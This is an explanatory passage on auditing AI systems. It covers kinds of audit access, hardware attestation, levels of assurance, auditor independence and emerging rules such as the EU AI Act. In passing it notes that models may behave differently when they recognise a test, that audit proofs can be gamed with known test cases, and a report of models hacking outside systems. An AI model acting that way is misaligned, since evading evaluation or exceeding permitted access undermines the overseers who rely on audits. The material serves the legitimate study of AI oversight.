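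Tests also depend on records more than they seem to. The auditor in the refund case could trust her figure of 5.6 per cent only if the log contained every refund. Somebody had to tell her which programs could make payments, and if nobody had mentioned the older program, she would have missed two of the failures. Even a simple test result needs a reliable record of which version the tester used.

So neither kind of evidence is enough to support a broad claim such as "the lender's use of AI is safe". Kim and colleagues call process and outcomes "complementary but incomplete signals", and they cite Mökander's argument that an effective audit has to link the two. It is better to use each kind of evidence to decide what to look for in the other than to interview staff and run tests separately, then put both results in one report. The refund auditor used the policy to decide what to count, then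 used the failures she counted to decide which settings to examine.

One objection is that a small organisation may be unable to afford both. It can reasonably do less when mistakes are minor and easy to spot. For the holiday chatbot, checking 50 answers a month against the staff handbook may be enough, and a committee would add little. For a tool that refuses people loans, the mistakes are serious and mostly invisible, so the lender has a much weaker excuse for leaving out either kind.

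When documents conflict with a well-designed test of present performance, the auditor should normally give the test more weight. She should still find out why the documents were wrong, because the cause may affect other claims. If the lender's monitoring reports overstated the number of files underwriters opened because someone copied last year's figures, the auditor has a reason to recheck every other number that person supplied.

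## What auditors can see, and how strong a conclusion it allows

The auditor in the refund case could read the retailer's payment log, open its software settings and test its agent with dummy customers. Many auditors have much less access, and no kind of access reveals every fault.

### Six kinds of access

| Access | A fault it can reveal | A fault it must miss by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the system | The loan tool scores a man higher than a woman with an identical application | Underwriters accept its recommendations without reading the files |
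| The model's internal workings | A harmful ability that the developer's training had only suppressed | The lender's database sends the model the wrong income figure |
| Training and test data | Test questions also appear in the training data, so the scores are too high | The finished model makes an error although the data are sound |
| Logs of real use | The agent paid refunds without the required approval | The system would fail in a kind of case that has not come up yet |
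| Documents | The policy gives nobody the authority to switch the tool off | Staff ignore a sensible rule |
| Staff | Everyone in the office uses a shortcut that nobody has written down | Refusal rates differ slightly between groups, and nobody has noticed |

An auditor with black-box access can only submit queries and read the answers. One with white-box access can inspect everything inside the model, and grey-box access falls in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the system was built and is used, such as its data, documents and internal test results.

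### How far queries can go

Cen and Alur consider four things that an AI provider could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its learned settings, and the finished model. An auditor can use any of the first three to identify likely faults, but not to determine how the system behaves, because the same data, procedure and structure can produce different models. Suppose a supplier trains two loan models on the same records, and each misjudges 10 per cent of applicants. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 20 per cent. An auditor who has seen only the records cannot know which model the lender bought.

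Auditors can still learn something useful from the training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting or abandon it.

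They conclude that a meaningful audit needs at least the ability to query the finished model, and they compare querying to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Queries reveal few trade secrets, and they let the auditor try cases that have not arisen yet and repeat the same test after the provider changes the model.

But Cen and Alur overstate their case when they say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. A provider could connect the auditor to a better model than its customers get, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that adversarial testing cannot verify whether a supplier is serving the agreed model.

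What an auditor needs beyond queries depends on the claim. For a claim about a rate, such as how often a tool selects women compared with men, queries are probably enough if she knows what the real applicants are like. If a supplier claims to have removed a customer's records from a model, she may also need to know how the supplier trained it.

The burden of proof also affects how much access an auditor is likely to get. When the auditor must prove non-compliance, the provider gains by handing over as little as possible, whereas a provider that must prove compliance has a reason to open its files. Cen and Alur add that a test that presumes compliance can fail to reject that presumption but can never confirm it with statistical significance.

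### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the system. A system accepts far more inputs than an auditor can try, so she has to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. She also cannot test one component, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, separately from the rest. When she finds a fault, she can learn little about its cause from the system's answers.

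An auditor with white-box access can calculate which input changes are most likely to make the model fail, which is usually faster than trial and error. She can also train the model a little further, since this sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed.

Studying the model's internal state may even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to each user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can at best collect examples in which it doesn't tailor its answers. Establishing that the model's internal state contains no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to base the tailoring on. This is hard to establish, because an auditor who finds no trace might have used a method too weak to detect it, and Casper and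 colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

For the consumer lender, information about the model, such as the supplier's test results, would often be more useful than the model's internal state. If those results show that the supplier never tested the loan tool on applicants with foreign income, the auditor can test those cases first.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how often auditors should go beyond queries. Cen and Alur call queries a minimum and accept that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because tailoring an audit to each system takes scarce time and skill. That is a good reason for a lender with a dozen minor tools to rely mainly on queries and its own logs, but a weaker one when a hidden fault could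 do serious harm.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run analyses through an interface while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Designing a safe interface is still difficult, because some results would let the auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Contracts and professional penalties can deter deliberate leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

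### When the organisation only rents the model

The lender can give an auditor access to its settings, logs, documents and staff, and let her query the loan tool. But even if it is willing, it cannot show her the inside of the model. Its supplier cannot either, because both only rent the model and do not have a copy.

The lender could use its contract with the supplier to ask for the exact version of the model, notice of updates, permission for its auditor to run large tests, and copies of earlier audit reports. But the supplier can pass on only the rights it has obtained itself, so its contract with the model's developer must include the same terms. A small lender will rarely have the bargaining power to insist on this. It may be more realistic for one auditor to examine the model for many customers, with each customer then having someone check its own settings and use.

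The developer could let that auditor study confidential material in a secure room, on the developer's premises and equipment, without letting her take copies away. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lender would still see only the auditor's conclusions, so it would have to trust her judgement about material it could not check.

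### Proofs that a test took place

Some of that trust can be replaced with technical proof. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype around a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. It works in four steps:

1. The chip signs a statement of which software is running in the environment, so the auditor and the model's provider can both check that it is the software they agreed on.
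2. The provider loads the model and the auditor loads the test. Both are encrypted, so neither party sees the other's secrets.
3. The environment runs the test and publishes the result with digital fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. When a customer later uses the model in another such environment, the software checks the model's fingerprint and attaches proof to each answer that it came from the tested model.

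Schnabl and colleagues tried the testing steps on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price.

The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a less compressed version. The difference matters because the scheme allows a provider to test a compressed model and then deploy the full one. The proof would correctly link the two, but a customer would still have to decide whether the compressed model's result was good evidence about the full model.

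In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the proof also covers the software and its start-up settings, and the system refuses to load a model whose files do not match the expected fingerprints. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that shielded environments on graphics processors could not yet spread one job over several processors, as large models often require. It also warned that attackers can sometimes learn secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Everyone also has to trust the company that made the chip.

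A zero-knowledge proof avoids that dependence on the chip. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes these proofs as still requiring far too much computation for routine use with large language models. It proposes shielded hardware instead, so that a rejected applicant or an appeal board could verify how a funding body's AI had assessed a proposal.

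Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model with a proven accuracy of more than 99 per cent on the auditor's test cases, but it was right less than 30 per cent of the time on new cases of the same kind. The proof was valid, but the model's builders had known the test cases in advance.

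Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this sort of cheating. They propose using fresh test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. For example, the provider could commit to a fingerprint of its model before the auditor draws the cases.

The proof also does not cover anything around the model, including the lender's database and its underwriters. It has to come from the machine that runs the model, so a lender that rents a model cannot produce the proof by itself. A lender could produce it by running a downloadable model on suitable hardware. Applicants might then want to check the lender too, since a deployer may lie about which model it uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threat alongside cheating by developers and users.

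### Limited and reasonable assurance

After gathering evidence, an auditor has to decide how firmly to word the conclusion. Accountants have rules for this in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers work on subjects other than past financial accounts and allows two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. One of the standard's examples is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." ("Material" means important enough to matter to the report's readers.)

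For limited assurance, an auditor does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. She may rely more on asking staff questions and comparing totals, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls. She can write only that "nothing has come to our attention" that causes her to believe the organisation has not complied. Her report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

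A limited assurance conclusion is easy to misread as confirmation that nothing is wrong, but its value depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. According to the standard, limited assurance can range from a little more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level. Two reports with the same conclusion may therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the summary of that work is the part to read first.

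When an organisation withholds evidence that could be material, the auditor must either qualify her conclusion with "except for" or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter and recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without a good reason.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for leading AI developers. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verification.

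An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff. She might report that she found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level can expose glaring gaps in the company's safety work, but it can't rule out deliberate deception, because the auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value.

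An AAL-2 audit takes months and gives moderate assurance. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and interviews across several departments. She repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one in use. She could conclude that the company's tests produced the results it reported and that it followed its release rules. The audit should catch a company that reports only its flattering results, but it may miss one that hides an entire system, because the auditor assumes that the areas she samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

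High assurance, AAL-3, requires an engagement of several years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine any decision, and monitor the company's systems continuously. They could conclude that no secret training run has exceeded an agreed size. Most concealment would fail, but a company might still succeed by tampering with the monitoring or colluding with others.

AAL-4 gives very high, continuous assurance. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, dismantle sample chips to look for tampering, and use hardware proofs of the kind described above. Their conclusions should hold even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. The only ways left to cheat should be evasion methods the designers never thought of and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. Proposed uses include verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

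In January the authors thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

### Whether the levels suit an ordinary firm

Applied literally, the AALs do not suit the lender in the earlier example. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost far more than the £100,000 a year that a good loan tool was worth to it. Much of the money would also go on checking for dangers that matter little here, since the lender has no secret training runs and its applicants have more to fear from wrongful refusals than from tampered chips. The lender also could not give an auditor the required access, because it rents the model and cannot supply several versions of it or switch off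 the developer's safety filters.

The levels also rate confidence in a company as a whole. ISAE 3000 suits the lender better because it lets an auditor give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on separate claims. An auditor with the lender's complete records could give reasonable assurance that underwriters opened every low-scoring file, limited assurance about wrongful refusals, and no conclusion about the rented model.

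Each AAL lists what an audit at that level cannot detect and what the auditor has assumed about the company's honesty, and this practice is still worth borrowing. A sentence such as "we assumed that the log was complete and did not test this" is easy to add, and the lender's board would learn a good deal from it.

### One finding at two levels

Suppose the lender claims that, between January and June, an underwriter reviewed every low-scoring application before the lender refused it. There were 6,000 of these applications. The lender and its auditor agree in advance that more than 60 missed reviews would be material.

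For limited assurance, the auditor interviews the head of underwriting, compares the monthly totals of low-scoring files and completed reviews, and examines 20 files chosen at random. She finds nothing wrong and writes:

> Based on one interview, monthly totals and 20 files, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender failed, in any material respect, to review low-scoring applications before refusing them. This work provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would.

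For reasonable assurance, she matches all 6,000 applications with the log of who opened which file and when, and confirms that staff cannot edit the log. She also checks that the files stayed open long enough for someone to read them. She writes:

> In our opinion, the lender reviewed low-scoring applications before refusing them, in all material respects, from January to June. We checked all 6,000 applications and found 11 that nobody had reviewed.

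Suppose that underwriters had reviewed 300 files twice and another 300 never. The monthly totals could still match, and a random sample of 20 files would have about a 36 per cent chance of including none of the unreviewed ones. The auditor could then have signed the limited conclusion in good faith. If she had matched every application with the log, she would have found all 300 unreviewed files.

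## Independence: who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor who has found a fault may still keep it out of her report, perhaps because she expects the lender to hire somebody more agreeable next year. Independence makes this less likely. It has five parts:

- The auditor has no stake in the result.
- She had no part in designing what she examines.
- She controls the scope and method of the audit.
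- She is free to publish what she finds.
- Her pay does not depend on the finding.

A reader can check most of these five things by asking a few questions or reading the contract, although nobody can directly observe whether an auditor is unbiased.

A pass is weaker evidence when the auditor's independence is in doubt. In the earlier test of 200 refusals, a pass left a buyer about 87 per cent confident that the loan tool met its claim. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the auditor would pass the tool whatever she found. A tool that meets the claim would then pass about 97 per cent of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would pass about 40 per cent of the time. A pass should then leave the buyer only about 71 per cent confident.

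An honest auditor can also produce a misleading result if someone else controls the audit's scope or publication. A supplier that knows its tool handles foreign income badly can exclude applicants with foreign income from the audit contract. Or it can commission several confidential audits and publish only the best one, which misleads readers just as repeating a test until the system passes would.

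### Four hard cases

| | Internal audit department | Consultancy that sold the controls | Non-profit with a developer's access | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | No, the auditors work for the organisation | No, a bad report would discredit its own work | Mostly, but it wants to keep its access | Mostly, but it may have approved the system earlier |
| No part in the design | Yes, if it stays out of daily operations | No | Yes, unless it also gave advice | Usually |
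| Control over scope and method | Partly, if the board approves its plans | Rarely, since the client writes the contract | Partly, after negotiation | Yes, within its legal powers |
| Freedom to publish | No | Rarely | Depends on the agreement | Usually, subject to secrecy laws |
| Pay unaffected by the finding | Partly, if managers cannot set its pay | No, if it hopes to sell more services | Yes, if donors pay for the work | Yes |

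The consultancy's independence is the easiest to judge. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many of those services to the listed companies they audit. A firm that examines a lender's AI in a voluntary audit may face no such rule unless its profession imposes one.

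A non-profit evaluator's independence is harder to judge. It may take no money from the developer but still depend on it for access, which is mainly what makes its reports worth reading. An evaluator that annoys a developer could lose that access, so it might soften a finding without anyone asking it to.

A regulator comes closest to meeting all five conditions, and the organisation it examines cannot dismiss it. But the regulator may lack the skill to test a language model or the legal power to require an audit. The British data-protection regulator audited recruitment tools with the companies' consent, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

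### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that independence changes results comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

Gujarat required many factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Auditors measured pollutants in the air and waste water and sent their readings to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine a factory or close it. However, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

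For two years from 2009, the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system at 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The experiment changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again. These visits are called back-checks.
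4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them. So the difference came much more from how auditors were hired, paid and checked than from which auditors the factories got.

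The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme cases. Truthful reports seem to have worked partly because a regulator with real powers could use them to decide where to act. In 2015 the regulator wrote random assignment into its rules.

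The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Anyone who copies only part of it may not get the same results. Random assignment, for example, might achieve little if the factory still paid the auditor.

### What carries over to AI audits

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest, because most organisations that commission one choose and pay the auditor. Even under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which allowed X to replace one that had given it negative opinions.

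The remedy could carry over too, at least for similar organisations using similar tools. Suppose 40 lenders each paid £25,000 a year into a fund run by their regulator. The fund could assign each lender an auditor at random from a qualified list, then send a second team to repeat part of the work at eight of them. If each of these back-checks cost half as much as an audit, they would add 10 per cent to the total cost.

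The experiment also helps refine the fifth condition. An auditor's pay should not depend on whether she finds a fault, but it can reasonably depend on whether her finding is accurate.

The biggest difference between auditing factory emissions and auditing AI is measurement. Emissions have a legal limit in fixed units, and a second technician can test the same chimney, but wrongful refusals have no agreed unit, and two competent teams of underwriters could disagree about the same file. The AI system may also have changed before the second team arrives. A back-check on AI would therefore need the stored outputs, the exact version and settings of the system, and criteria clear enough for another team to apply.

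Expertise is another difference, because the experiment mainly tackled dishonesty among people who knew how to take a reading. Someone auditing an AI system may report everything she found and still miss the fault, so random assignment makes sense only among auditors who have shown that they can do the particular job. For the most advanced models, there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference.

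Finally, Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but a company that volunteers for an audit can refuse a randomly chosen auditor. The companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. The full remedy probably requires a law, or a large customer that makes it a condition of purchase.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It gave six staff from METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its risk reports, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also supplied them with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. This improves on METR's earlier review of the company's risk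 report, which Anthropic could have blocked.

Anthropic can still require redactions. The first published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible given the subject, but the redactions mean that outsiders must take much of the reasoning on trust.

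METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A lender could give its own auditor the same right at almost no cost, and readers who knew roughly where a report had gaps could at least ask about them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also names the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Its evaluation may still be sound, but readers would want to know how Accenture keeps that work separate from the partnership.

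The harshest criticism of the METR arrangement came before its terms were public. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably have required METR to withdraw.

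The objection about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The embarrassment of doing so gives METR some protection, but only while people are paying attention.

The point about social ties is fair but harder to act on. Few people can assess the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked together. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer might leave nobody competent. A more practical approach would be to disclose the ties, as METR did, and keep people off a particular review if they have close personal relationships at the developer. The lender can avoid the problem more easily by finding an auditor who has never met its staff.

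A developer could also give several assessors access at once. It would then find it harder to pressure any one of them, because a softened report might stand out from the others. But if the assessors had separate scopes, they might not examine any of the same things, and they could all miss a fault that fell between their scopes.

Greater access can also make an evaluator less independent. Someone who spends months in a company's offices learns things a visitor would miss, but also gets to know the people there and probably comes to like them. Evaluators could be rotated every year or two, though each replacement would have to learn the company again. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would let outsiders check an embedded evaluator's work.

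### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation by the industry and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

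Under the accord described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure those controls work, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Each company must partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

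The phrase "as intended" largely leaves the company to decide what a control should do, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as intended. In accountants' terms, the accord calls for a check of operating effectiveness but does not clearly call for a check of design. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings also go to the board committee with no duty to publish them, although the companies said the layers would give customers and the public confidence.

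Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. She points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither skill qualifies a person to assess everything.

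Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. But her criticism is correct, because the clause on outside auditors doesn't define "independent". Fixing this with strict entry requirements could exclude small research groups that are good at finding faults in models but have never applied for accreditation. It could also make audits too expensive for smaller developers, a danger Desai acknowledges.

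In December the six companies (now with SpaceX in place of xAI) each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before those standards exist. Each company will then choose the standard its auditor applies, unless the auditors help to write it, in which case they will partly judge their own work.

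### Who checks the auditor

An organisation that supervises auditors might need supervising too, but the chain of checks can end once an auditor would lose more by making a false report than an honest one.

Suppose a false pass would help an auditor keep a client worth £20,000, and getting caught would cost her £500,000 in lost work. If a second team back-checks a share *q* of her audits and always exposes a false pass, the expected cost of lying is £500,000 × *q*, which exceeds £20,000 once *q* is above 4 per cent. If the second team exposes only half of the false passes it checks, *q* has to be above 8 per cent. A small number of back-checks can therefore deter false passes, but only if an auditor who is caught really does lose the work. One who could open a new firm under another name the next month would lose much less, so she would need checking far more often.

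Most existing supervision of auditors relies mostly on evidence about their processes. In accreditation, for example, a recognised body examines whether an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. It reviews procedures and qualifications, and may watch some audits. The usual weakness of such evidence is that an auditor's procedures may be better than her work.

Supervisors could collect behavioural evidence as well. Testing laboratories often take part in proficiency tests, in which several of them receive identical samples and an organiser compares their results. An organiser could test AI auditors in a similar way by planting ten faults in a copy of a loan tool, giving the copy to several firms, and publishing how many faults each one found. This would also measure any differences in how assessors judge the same evidence, a concern raised by the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed.

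*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also includes public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would be subject to these rules but would also gain from the demand for audits.

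Experience in accounting suggests that a body overseeing AI auditors would find many deficient audits. In 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, inspectors from the American audit oversight board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of the opinion. The inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. But licensed professionals carried out these audits under detailed standards, while AI auditors have no common licence or agreed standards.

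Britain planned to build up the profession more gradually. According to the UK government's roadmap of September 2025, more than 524 companies sold AI assurance and together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, a figure that could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035. Ministers promised to set up a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, as a step towards professional certification. They also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. That label does not show whether the next government has kept the plan, so an organisation should not rely on the promised certification when it chooses an auditor.

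A code of ethics may also achieve less than its drafters hope. The Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems presumably had the same ethics under each, so any difference in their reporting probably came from the systems.

American proposals focus more on which institution should do the checking. Some would create private "independent verification organizations" to certify AI models, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, while others would set up a single semi-independent testing body or place outside assessors within companies. Competing private certifiers could work faster than a single body, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a poorly built system could neglect the harms that affect people most. For example, a certifier might be strict about cyberattacks but not check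 how often a tool refuses loans to people who would have repaid them.

### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors cannot publish their findings and work for the organisation they examine, but they have three advantages that no outsider can fully match.

Internal auditors already know the organisation, whereas an outsider may need a week to learn that the lender's refunds and loans run through different programs, or that one branch still uses an old spreadsheet. Internal auditors can also start earlier, often before launch, as in the audit that Raji and colleagues designed. They also cost less per day. If an internal auditor costs the lender £80,000 a year, including overheads, one day a week of her time on the loan tool costs £16,000 and provides about 45 days a year. The same money would buy 16 days from an outside specialist at £1,000 a day.

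Frequent access matters because AI systems change so often. An internal auditor can rerun the tests the day after an update, whereas an outside auditor may not return for months.

The main weakness of an internal auditor is that managers can ignore her findings. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave the warnings had the knowledge and early access, but they could not make anyone act.

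An organisation can reduce this problem by having its internal auditors report directly to a board committee, which also approves their budget and is the only body that can dismiss their head. The internal auditors should also stay out of building and running the systems they examine. If the lender's auditor wrote the instructions for the loan tool, somebody else has to audit those instructions. These rules protect the auditor from the loan department's manager but do not make her independent of the lender. Her reports can reasonably reassure the board, but a regulator or a refused applicant would want more assurance.

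In most organisations, internal auditors could sensibly do the frequent testing while an outsider checks a sample of it, as the back-check teams did in Gujarat. Suppose the lender's auditor re-examines 200 refusals and records a result for each. The outside auditor chooses 40 of them at random and has independent underwriters review them again. If the internal auditor had misreported 20 of the 200, the chance that the sample contained none of those 20 would be less than 1 per cent. The outsider would also need to check that the 200 were a fair sample, because an internal auditor who had picked only easy files could report every one correctly.

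## Audits required by law, and what New York's hiring law produced

A company that volunteers for an audit can refuse an auditor it dislikes or keep the result to itself. A law can remove those choices and fine companies that disobey, which the voluntary White House accord cannot do. But most AI laws require less than an outside audit.

| What the law demands | Examples | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
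| Documents | California's and New York State's laws on large AI developers | Whoever reads them |
| Self-assessment | The EU AI Act for most high-risk uses; Canada's impact assessments for federal departments | The organisation itself |
| Tests | The EU AI Act's rule that providers must test high-risk systems before selling them | The provider, against thresholds it has chosen |
| An outside audit | The EU's Digital Services Act; Illinois's law on AI developers; New York City's law on hiring tools | An auditor whom the company usually chooses and pays |

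An outside audit doesn't always produce better evidence than the other three. The auditors who checked only whether online platforms had documented a process learned less about the platforms' algorithms than an honest supplier learns by testing its product on real cases.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, and declare that it does. For hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, the provider does this check without an outside assessor, so the supplier of the consumer lender's loan tool would approve its own product.

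Some systems do have to be checked by an outside body, which the Act calls a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces at a distance or infers people's emotions, need one unless they have fully applied official European standards. AI in a product such as a medical device needs one if the existing rules for that product require an outside check. For a biometric system, the notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents, and it must test the system's behaviour itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

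The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But it does not specify what error rate is acceptable in a loan tool, so two providers could choose very different thresholds and both comply.

Deployers have lighter duties. The lender would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with authority to intervene, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Because it uses AI for credit scoring, it would also have to assess the tool's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and notify a regulator of the results. It would not have to hire an auditor or measure how often the tool wrongly refuses its own applicants.

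These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2026 legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, nobody can study whether suppliers approve their own products too easily.

### Illinois's audits of AI developers

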